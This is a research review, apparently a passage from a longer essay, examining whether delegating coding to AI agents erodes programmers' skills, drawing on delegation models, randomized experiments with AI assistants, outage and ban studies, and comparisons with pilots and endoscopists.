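Two people could agree on how much programmers delegate and how fast they forget, yet expect anything from a collapse in skill to no decline, because they disagree about r, how much programmers learn from supervising. Much of the dispute over deskilling is about whether reading a diff is real practice, which implies a high r, or reviewers approve code without checking it carefully, which implies a low one. The forgetting rate, b, matters too. With b at 0.02, even a programmer who delegates 90% of her coding and learns nothing from supervising would settle at a skill level of 0.60, though she would have reached 0.94 without delegating.

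Nobody has a good general value for r. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar model and assumes a low r, meaning that people learn something from AI-assisted work but far less than from working alone. LeadDev describes two Infobip interns who used AI every day and turned to it first when stuck. One asked follow-up questions until they could explain the code, and grew by three points, the most in their group. The other accepted the code with little review and didn't grow. Two interns are too few to settle the question, but they illustrate how r could depend on the way a person supervises the AI. Experiments such as Anthropic's, with 52 mostly junior engineers, can examine this more carefully.

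A single r also can't represent differences between skills. Reviewing code might be excellent practice for finding security faults and almost useless for remembering syntax. That would be a fairly good result if we judge losses by whether they leave a programmer with false beliefs about her software, since forgetting syntax is less likely to do that than losing the ability to find security faults.

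### When less skill leads to more delegation

The model so far leaves out the tendency to delegate more as skill declines, because the programmer delegates the same share of her work however good she is. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this feedback loop mathematically. In its model, people delegate more when the AI does better than they would alone, and less when it does worse.

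One paper found that if the amount of delegation is fixed, skill always ends up at the same level, wherever it started. If delegation responds to performance, people can end up either highly skilled and delegating nothing, or low-skilled and delegating everything. Small differences in their initial skill or habits can determine which outcome they reach.

The illustrative model behaves similarly with one more invented rule, under which a programmer delegates 90% of her work while her skill is below 0.5, because the agent is better than she is, and 20% once it is above. Assuming that supervising the agent teaches her nothing, she improves to 0.71 if she starts at 0.55 but declines to 0.23 if she starts at 0.45.

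If supervising is instead 30% as good for her skill as writing code, the programmer who starts at 0.45 slowly improves. Once she passes 0.5, she begins to write more of her own code, and she ends up at 0.72, so the trap is gone. But a better agent would bring it back. If the agent is good enough that she delegates heavily until her skill reaches 0.6, she gets stuck at 0.53. If that threshold is 0.75, even an expert eventually declines to 0.53.

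Huang and Vishnoi likewise found that more people end up in the low-skill state when AI is more capable. In their model, people in that state gain skill by learning from the AI's work, but they stay in it because their skill approaches the AI's without exceeding it, so they never have a reason to delegate less.

Huang and Vishnoi also proved that AI can improve people's work at first but leave it worse in the long run than if they had never used AI. That result needs more caution, because it rests on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising alone eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If agents stay ahead of even a well-practised programmer, she may lose skill without her work getting worse. Huang and Vishnoi say they wanted to show the general pattern and did not fit the model to real people.

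A programmer could break the loop by capping how much she delegates, regardless of her skill. In the illustrative model, someone who never delegates more than half her work settles at a skill level of 0.60 or higher, even if supervising teaches her nothing. Huang and Vishnoi suggest cutting back quickly whenever the AI does worse than she would have done, or taking the lost practice into account each time she delegates. They also consider penalties for detected AI work, which might suit a classroom but make little sense for a firm that wants its staff to use agents.

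The loop can also end because the programmer has no more coding to delegate. Russo already writes no code by hand, so he can't delegate more of it even if his skill falls. His skill now depends on how much he learns from reviewing diffs, though a reviewer whose skill has declined may understand less of each diff and so learn less from it.

Whether a programmer could recover lost skill depends on how well people can learn when they have little skill left. In the illustrative model, a programmer whose skill has fallen to 0.23 and who stops delegating is back at about 0.73 within six months. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) assumes that people learn in proportion to the ability they have left, so in its model someone who has lost nearly all of it can't recover even if the AI disappears. That seems too pessimistic for coding, since every programmer once learned it from nothing. But relearning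 it would take months of slower work, which someone would have to pay for.

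## What do experiments show about learning and understanding?

Experiments can test how much programmers learn from AI-written code by giving some people an AI and others a weaker one or none, then testing everyone without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) did this with programmers who were learning an unfamiliar tool. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students understood a program after an agent had written it for them. These experiments measure skill formation and code understanding, so they can't show whether people lose skills they already have.

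### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people through a crowd-work website and paid each a flat $150. All of them programmed in Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website. Programmers often learn to write such programs on the job.

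Half the participants, chosen at random, got a chat assistant in a panel beside their code. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had access to their code, and would produce a full, correct solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones.

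The participants then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. They had to find bugs in Trio code, say what a piece of code does, and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, because an AI or a web search can easily fix a syntax error. The quiz therefore tested abilities that a programmer needs to supervise an AI.

The AI group averaged about 50%, but the published figures for the group without AI differ. Anthropic, which supported the study through a fellowship programme, gives 67% in its summary, although the chart there shows about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap between the groups as 17%, but they also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4%. When they revised the paper in February 2026, they listed corrections only to a table of participants and a link. The gap of about 15 percentage points is the safer figure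 because it comes from the raw points.

That gap is fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about three-quarters of the people who worked without AI. A gap this big would turn up by chance about one time in a hundred if AI made no difference (p = 0.01).

It is harder to say how much less the AI users learned, because nobody took the quiz without doing the tasks first. If a general knowledge of Python was enough to score 20%, the AI group learned two-thirds as much as the others. If it was enough to score 40%, they learned two-fifths as much.

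The AI didn't clearly save time either. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39), although all 26 of them completed both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke points out that many AI users also retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. Goedecke calculates that, excluding them, the AI users were 25% faster. The retypers did no better on the quiz than those who pasted, so retyping code may not help people learn about it.

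The largest gap was on the debugging questions and the smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the number of errors people ran into, a median of three without AI and one with it. Some of those errors forced people to learn how Trio works. For example, a programmer who calls an asynchronous function but forgets to wait for it gets a warning, and to clear it she has to work out when the function runs. Agents might take away this incidental learning. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, and they didn't control how many errors each person ran into, so their explanation is only a plausible guess.

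Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience. Long experience with other code doesn't seem to have protected people much when they had to learn a new library. However, these experience groups were small, and only four people had coded for less than four years.

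### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
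| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people whose AI use fit the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, at least as good as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These results don't prove that AI harms only people who let it think for them, or that asking for explanations protects everyone who does it.

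The data can't show that the way participants used the assistant caused their quiz scores, because they chose how to use it. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask good conceptual questions, and would probably have done well on the quiz without AI. The people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, so many of them may have been struggling before they asked. They also scored lower than the people who delegated everything, which would be surprising if delegation itself harmed learning. The 86% average score comes from only two people.

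*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes the same distinction. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the AI, so they can say that access caused the lower average score, but their comparison between patterns of use is only descriptive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds this problem across the research. Experimenters have randomized which tool people get, but not how they use it or how hard they think. To find out whether explanations help, researchers would have to tell a random half of the AI users to ask for them.

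### A game the students didn't write

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, since people who use an agent have even less to do. Balepur and colleagues tested an agent, but measured whether people understood the program they had just made rather than what they had learned.

The researchers recruited 59 computer science students at two American colleges, from undergraduates to doctoral students, and kept the 54 who passed attention checks. The students had 50 minutes to build a web page for a variation on tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a whole row or column. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly and showed them each change to accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets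 of up to five lines, so they had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

Each student then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it. Another AI model wrote the questions about each student's program, and Balepur and colleagues checked samples of them for mistakes. In one type of question, students saw two snippets that do the same thing and had to pick the one from their own program. Another type asked what would happen if part of the code changed. For instance, a script uses a label to find the line that announces whose turn it is. If someone renames the label but not the reference to it in the script, the announcement never updates.

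| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The agent users averaged about 67% across the four types, and the chatbot users about 84%. Balepur and colleagues put the overall effect at more than 0.8 standard deviations, slightly larger than in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

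The agent users barely recognized their own programs, scoring 59% on the two-snippet questions, where guessing would get about 50%. This result is the easiest to dismiss, because people naturally remember the wording of lines they typed, and a programmer can understand a program well without remembering which of two equivalent phrasings it uses. It matters more that the agent users often didn't know what a piece of code was for, since a programmer who is wrong about that misunderstands her software.

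The groups did equally well on the questions about changes, which come closest to testing whether a student can predict how the program will behave. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves, though not how its code works. Each student answered at most three of these questions, so the study could have missed a real gap of 10 or 15 points. Still, the result counts against the idea that the agent users understood nothing.

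### Better code, less understanding

In the last part of the experiment, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game by adding a win for taking all four corners, different colours for the two players' symbols, and a reset button. Both groups used the chatbot instead of the agent, so they again had to write the code themselves.

The agent users did about as well as the others, although they should have done worse if understanding matters. They were an estimated 4 percentage points ahead, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points behind to 24 ahead.

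The agent users started from better code, because the agent had met more of the original requirements than the chatbot users had. Balepur and colleagues separated this advantage from the effect of understanding using regression, which estimates how one measurement varies with another while holding others fixed. Among students whose first version was equally complete, the agent users tended to do worse on the extension. In a further model that also included students' scores on a web programming quiz, better starting code added about 18 points to the agent users' result and poorer understanding took away about 20. The remaining 6-point difference in their favour was too uncertain to mean much.

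So the agent's good code hid the harm of not understanding it, at least for a small extension to a small game. That could well be an acceptable trade-off for someone who only ever needs small extensions. But the calculation relies on an assumption that the experiment couldn't check, because Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the tools but not the level of understanding. A student who was tired, or who only wanted the course credit, might have learned little about the game and also made little effort to extend it. The model would then attribute the effect of low effort to poor understanding.

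The gap between the groups also remained when Balepur and colleagues added the completeness of the game to their regression for comprehension. They checked this because chatbot users may have had easier questions, as their games were less complete. Adding completeness raised the share of variation explained only from 40% to 42%.

Using the agent also hid differences in skill. Students who started out knowing more about web programming built more complete games with the chatbot, but not with the agent, because nearly every agent user's game worked well. The students who knew more still understood their code better with either tool, so a manager who saw only the finished games could not have told which agent users understood what they had submitted.

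### Copied prompts and unread edits

Balepur and colleagues looked for habits that might explain why some agent users understood more than others. Almost all of the users copied at least some of the task's requirements into the agent's prompt, and 79% of all prompts were copied. The 25 students who did this averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Nine students put some requirements into technical terms, for instance by naming the page element that should show a message, and averaged 74%.

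The students also differed in how they reviewed the agent's edits. Seven accepted changes one file at a time and averaged 78%. Twenty accepted all the changes at once and averaged 66%. Six sent the next prompt without accepting or rejecting the changes, which accepted them automatically, and averaged 62%. A student could appear in several groups. Even those who went file by file scored lower than the average chatbot user, so careful review may teach people something, but less than writing the code would.

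The careful reviewers had also scored higher on the web-programming quiz, 71% against 60% for those who accepted changes automatically. The links between habits and understanding persisted when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, but they regard the analysis as exploratory. A short quiz can't measure everything that makes one student more careful than another. A student may also review one file at a time because she already understands the files.

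One result conflicts with the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, no better than the students who copied requirements. Six students are too few to prove much, and they may have asked because they were lost. But the same doubts apply to the small groups in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for explanations and did well.

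### How much would carry over to a job?

Both experiments used models that were already old when the results came out. Goedecke found it strange that a study with Anthropic's support used GPT-4o when much better models were available. Newer models could change the results in either direction. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves the programmer fewer errors to learn from, but it may explain its code better and point out what she has misunderstood.

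The tasks were short, and everyone took the test immediately afterwards. Learning a library for a job takes weeks. Somebody who uses Trio with an AI every day may catch up with a colleague who learned it by hand, or may never catch up if they delegate every day. Neither experiment followed people for long enough to show which happens.

The participants had little reason to care whether they understood the code. Shen and Tamkin told them that a quiz would follow, but also told them to work as fast as they could, and paid everyone the same. Balepur and colleagues gave students extra credit for taking part, and only 16% expected to have to extend their game. A programmer who will be responsible for a system for years has a much better reason to read its code. But many professional programmers are also in a hurry and expect someone else to maintain what they build.

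The chatbot group in Balepur's experiment also had AI, so the results can't show how agent users compare with people who have no AI. The comparison is still useful because both groups could get help from the same model and differed mainly in who wrote the code, which is what delegation changes. The extension task may have slightly favored the chatbot users, because they had already spent up to 50 minutes with the chatbot while the agent users had a five-minute warm-up.

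Balepur and colleagues chose the restricted chatbot partly because it is hard to stop people from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment website and checked screen recordings to enforce the rule.

Goedecke objects that learning less from each task doesn't mean learning less overall. AI users who learn 75% as much from each task may still learn more overall if they finish more tasks, though they would need to finish a third more to break even. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment saved about two minutes out of 25, which is far too little, but an agent may save much more on routine work. The argument also depends on shallow lessons adding up to deeper understanding. Ten tasks that each teach a programmer roughly what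 a library is for may never teach her to debug it, and Goedecke suspects that nothing really replaces working through the code by hand.

### Other experiments on coding

Bergh and Vassar (2026) ran the closest thing to a replication, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. They gave three short C programming tasks to students at an Australian university, most of them near-beginners, and analysed the results of 55. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the tasks and the others 69%. But when the students then answered ten questions from memory about the programs and the ideas in them, the ChatGPT users scored lower, at 41% compared with 53%.

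Bergh and Vassar repeated the questions two days later, which makes theirs a rare study with a delayed test. The scores had barely changed, at 39% for the ChatGPT users and 52% for the students without AI, so the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Straight after the tasks, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users.

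But the ChatGPT users spent only about 16 minutes on the tasks, while the others spent 24. They may have remembered less because they spent less time on the material, and Bergh and Vassar say their design can't separate the effect of time from that of mental effort. Programmers who use agents to save time usually reduce both. About half the ChatGPT users wrote their own code and used the AI only to check or debug it, so the averages combine two different ways of working.

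Other experiments found no clear harm. In 2023, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave an AI code generator to some of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. According to *It's Complicated* (2026), those who had it did better during practice, and the groups did not differ significantly in overall correctness on tests without it, either immediately or a week later. AI may be less harmful to people learning the basics of programming, as these children were, than to those learning a new library, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

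In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of almost 4,000 lines. With GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but their scores on questions about the code did not differ significantly. Every student worked first without Copilot and then with it, after already spending half an hour in the same code. That head start could have hidden a loss of understanding, so the apparent conflict with Balepur's result may not be real. The students who understood the most also went back most often to look at code after writing it, which again could be a cause or a sign of understanding.

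Two coding studies in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), with 107 and 69 students, also found that access to a language model had no statistically significant effect on learning, though both estimates were negative, by 3 to 4 percentage points. Students who asked for solutions tended to learn less and those who asked for explanations tended to learn more, so an average near zero could combine gains for some students with losses for others. As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, though, the students chose what to ask.

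By far the largest trial had a partly favourable result. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) randomly offered some of the 5,831 students in an online coding class a chat with GPT-4. The offer reduced students' engagement with the course on average, but those who took it up did better in the exam. Nie and colleagues found this promising but warned that the drop in engagement left the long-term effect unclear. The students used a chat window for help with a beginners' course, which is very different from delegating a day's work to agents.

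### When AI helps people learn

The design of the tool can also matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared how 54 learners did with three AI systems. Some used an ordinary assistant, some used an AI that acted as a teacher, and some used AI Cosmos itself, which placed the same kind of help inside a workshop where learners wrote, ran and debugged code. A week later, everyone tried two new problems that required variations on what they had practised. The learners who had used the workshop improved the most, whether they had started with more knowledge or less. Everyone in the trial used AI, so it can't show that any of the three systems was better than practising without AI. It does suggest that results from one AI tool don't necessarily apply to others.

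Results from outside coding fit this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a randomized trial with about a thousand high-school students. Those with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on maths practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. In another trial, 968 people practised writing empathetic responses themselves while an AI gave them feedback and guidance, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. Maths and empathy are different enough that the comparison proves little by itself, but both results make sense if people learn mainly from what they do rather than what they are given.

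The strongest contrary evidence is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), in which 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and wrote an essay about it. Some were allowed to use any AI they liked, with GPT-4o already open on their screens, and about 70% of them did. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. They were still 4 points ahead a week later and also wrote better essays without help.

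Shen and Tamkin used the same model and 35-minute limit, but got the opposite result. One obvious difference is the subject. An essay writer who lets the AI do some of the drafting can spend more time reading, and Contractor and Reyes found a shift toward reading. A programmer who lets the AI do the coding doesn't see the errors that would have shown her what she had misunderstood. A student can also learn facts about gene editing from a good explanation, but people have to practise debugging.

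The instructions differed as well. Contractor and Reyes told students their main task was to learn, and paid them partly by how well they did, while Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% used it just to do the work for them. In the first session, those few wrote better essays than the students without AI, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they had to write without AI. Nobody has tried both sets of instructions on the same coding task, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results the instructions explain. If they explain much of it, the effect of AI on a programmer's learning will depend partly on whether her employer gives her time to learn.

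## Do experienced programmers lose skills they already had?

The experiments on learning do not settle whether experienced programmers lose skills, but reviews of the research sometimes treat the experiments as evidence of skill loss. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, says that novice developers who use AI "exhibit measurable skill atrophy". But atrophy is the loss of skills a person already has, and novices have had little time to build them.

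### What a test of actual loss would need

Suppose a firm gives 200 experienced programmers a day of tasks to do without AI. They find a bug in unfamiliar code, look for a security flaw in a diff, write a small program, and choose between two designs and defend the choice. Half of them, picked at random, then hand nearly all their coding to agents for a year, while the other half keep writing most of their own code. After the year, everyone does a new set of equally hard tasks, again without AI.

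To find out whether programmers have lost skills, researchers need to test them before and after they start using AI. A later test alone can't distinguish a programmer who has declined from one who was never very good. Programmers also have to take the tests without AI, because their results with it are a poor guide to what they can do alone. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who used AI did better with its help than they did alone shortly afterwards, while those who never asked for help kept improving.

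The comparison group matters because knowing what to expect often helps people do better on a test the second time. Suppose the delegators score 70 both times, while the programmers who write their own code rise from 70 to 76. If the 6 extra points come from familiarity with the test, the delegators should have gained them too, so they must have lost about 6 points of skill. If the points come from another year of writing code, the delegators missed some growth but lost no skill. The firm could find out which by having some of the programmers who write their own code take only the final test.

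It would also help to retest the delegators after they had coded by hand for a week or two, since a programmer may do badly on the first test only because she is out of the habit.

Nobody appears to have published a study like this on programmers by December 2026. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a broad review of research and commentary on AI-written software, found that people have rarely checked claims about such software after enough time has passed. One practical obstacle is finding programmers who will work without AI. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems and their effects, had trouble with selection and compliance in its trial of developers' productivity. It suggested running shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps paying more. Shorter experiments could work for measuring speed, but they would miss a skill that fades over a year.

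### Professional engineers, six months apart

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) is the closest thing to a long-term study of working programmers. It surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people who used AI coding assistants completed both surveys. The engineers rated whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when they used an assistant.

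By April, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Most had already said so in October, so there was little room for change. Vella and Blincoe also compared the three tasks that create code (designing, writing and refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does) with the three that check it (reviewing, testing and debugging). The balance shifted towards checking by about a quarter of a step on a five-step scale. The shift was modest but larger than chance would easily explain. None of the six tasks changed significantly by itself.

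These are the engineers' perceptions of how they spent their time. They support the first link in the chain, that delegation reduces practice at writing code, but they also suggest that practice at checking code replaces some of what is lost. The questionnaires included questions about skill development, but Vella and Blincoe did not report the answers in this paper, and the engineers took no coding test. Everyone in the study used AI, so there was no comparison group. The most common tools were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which left more of the coding to the engineer than today's agents do.

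### Outages and a ban

AI outages give researchers a natural experiment because programmers suddenly have to work without AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a record of outages and compared it with the activity of almost 9,000 accounts connected with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that shows when an account releases a new program.

On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts that released a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was still at 66% two days later and seemed to rebound the next day, though that could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% lower than usual. Trading programs already in use kept running, and the same people kept releasing other kinds of program at about their normal rate, so the cause was probably not a wider technical failure.

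The result suggests that many of these programmers depend on AI to finish new code, but it is weak evidence of whether they could manage without it. Someone who writes excellent code by hand might still stop work when the agent goes down, because it will be back by evening. Wu also cites a study in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They seem to have learned from it, though support workers who read suggested replies all day may learn more than programmers who barely look at the agent's code.

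Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a longer interruption. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using a sample of 88,022 people. Losing ChatGPT cut developers' output by 6.4% overall, and the effect was strongest among the less experienced. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied only the first days of the ban and found that less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced developers' overall output showed no systematic change. The two papers disagree about less experienced developers, but neither suggests that experienced developers' output suffered most.

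That is mildly reassuring about experienced developers in early 2023. ChatGPT had been out for only about four months and couldn't edit files, so hardly any developers had delegated enough work for long enough to forget how to do it. The same ban today would be a much harder test of whether they had kept their skills.

Bonabi and colleagues also report evidence against deskilling. Developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, which the paper counts as a fall in skill acquisition. But a developer can use a new language with ChatGPT's help without learning much of it, so this is a better measure of what developers tried than of what they learned.

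### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and better-controlled experiments, though they did not involve programming. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online and had them solve fraction problems or answer reading-comprehension questions. A randomly assigned group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the session. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

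| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The repeat is the most trustworthy of the fraction results. In the original, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the repeat, they first gave everyone a short test without AI and excluded people based on the results. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

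The repeat had a test before and after and a randomly assigned comparison group, so it looks like a small version of the experiment needed to measure actual skill loss. The 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the first test. People who asked for hints improved by 5 points, and the group without AI improved by 1. But the AI users chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

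People are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Some gave up sooner, but even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would explain only about half the gap in each experiment. The rest could be because they tried less hard, or because the other group had just warmed up for ten minutes. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, also warns that a drop in performance immediately after researchers withdraw help may reflect motivation or the sudden change in conditions.

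Liu and colleagues only tested people straight after removing the AI, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts. They present the results as evidence for gradual disempowerment and suggest that the effects could accumulate with daily use, but they say nobody knows whether they do. Performance doesn't always drop, either. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to diagnose the cause of a problem later answered questions about it without help, and there was no sign that the AI had harmed their performance.

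Programmers' loss of persistence may matter more than their loss of skill. Debugging a hard problem means being wrong for hours, and someone used to an agent that answers in two minutes might give up after twenty. She would fail a test of whether she had lost her skills, even though she still knew everything she needed to pass it.

### What pilots forgot

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and they learned to fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them less automation in some parts of the flight than in others. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, and all had trained to fly by hand and navigate by radio beacons. Eleven still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two practised with the other steering guidance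 off as well, and none still practised navigating by beacons.

The pilots could still fly by hand. As they approached the airport with the autopilot and steering guidance off, they strayed from their course once in 48 tries. They missed their assigned speed 7 times, compared with 4 when the autopilot was flying, and their altitude 5 times, compared with 1. These differences weren't statistically significant, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest decline.

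The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the computers normally handled, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed their altitude 5 times in 32, and those misses averaged almost 4,700 feet. When they flew by hand along a route the computer had calculated, their misses averaged about 730 feet. An error of several thousand feet looks more like forgetting a step in the descent than clumsy flying.

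About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or guidance. Their performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. So supervising may preserve a skill if the supervisor works through the problem along with the machine. Alternatively, pilots whose navigation skills had weakened may have found it harder to pay attention.

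In the illustrative model, r was a fixed number for how much supervising trains a programmer compared with writing code. The examples of the pilots and the two Infobip interns suggest that r depends on how a person supervises, which is probably the most useful lesson for programmers. A programmer may keep her skills if she predicts what a change should look like before she opens the diff, but may lose them if she scrolls through it during a meeting.

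The pilots did better at hand-flying than at navigation, but that is little reassurance for programmers, because most of their work is closer to navigation. The nearest thing they do to hand-flying is typing. But programmers have more time to think than pilots do, and they get more practice at catching mistakes. We also can't tell from the study how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same test years earlier and there was no comparison group who had kept navigating by beacon.

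### Doctors after three months of AI

A study of doctors comes closer to a proper before-and-after test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced AI to help find adenomas and the three months after. It included only examinations done without AI, in 1,443 patients.

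The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, which means they found adenomas in about one fewer patient out of every 17. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to a summary by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher.

Here, experienced professionals appear to have become worse at real work within months, which is what people fear for programmers. But the centres didn't decide at random who got the AI or when, and no comparison group of centres went without it. The detection rate could have fallen anyway if the patients examined without AI after the change were different, or if the doctors were busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and AI exposure was still associated with a lower chance of finding an adenoma, but they couldn't adjust for everything. By contrast, *Long-term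 learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. After three months with software that points out suspicious growths, a doctor may look less carefully when it is off, and might recover within days of noticing the lapse. Programmers who rely on an automated scanner to find security faults could develop the same habit. But the comparison may understate the risk of using agents, because the doctors still moved the camera and examined the bowel themselves. An agent does the whole job, so a programmer who delegates to it gives up much more practice.

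### How quickly skills fade and come back

The broadest evidence on forgetting predates AI coding agents. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. They lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person then did worse than about 92% of people had done before the break. Performance declined more on thinking tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed.

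Those results don't transfer directly to a programmer who has delegated for a year, because the people studied had stopped using the skill altogether, while she still reads code, answers questions about it and occasionally fixes something herself. She may also have fifteen years of practice, far more than a training course provides. But the pattern probably does carry over. She should expect little change after a holiday and more after a year, and her judgement about difficult code may suffer while she still types as fast as ever. Casner and colleagues describe the same pattern in an experiment from 1971, in which pilots who didn't fly for four months kept most of their control skills but forgot many of the procedures. American rules reflect this, since pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments.

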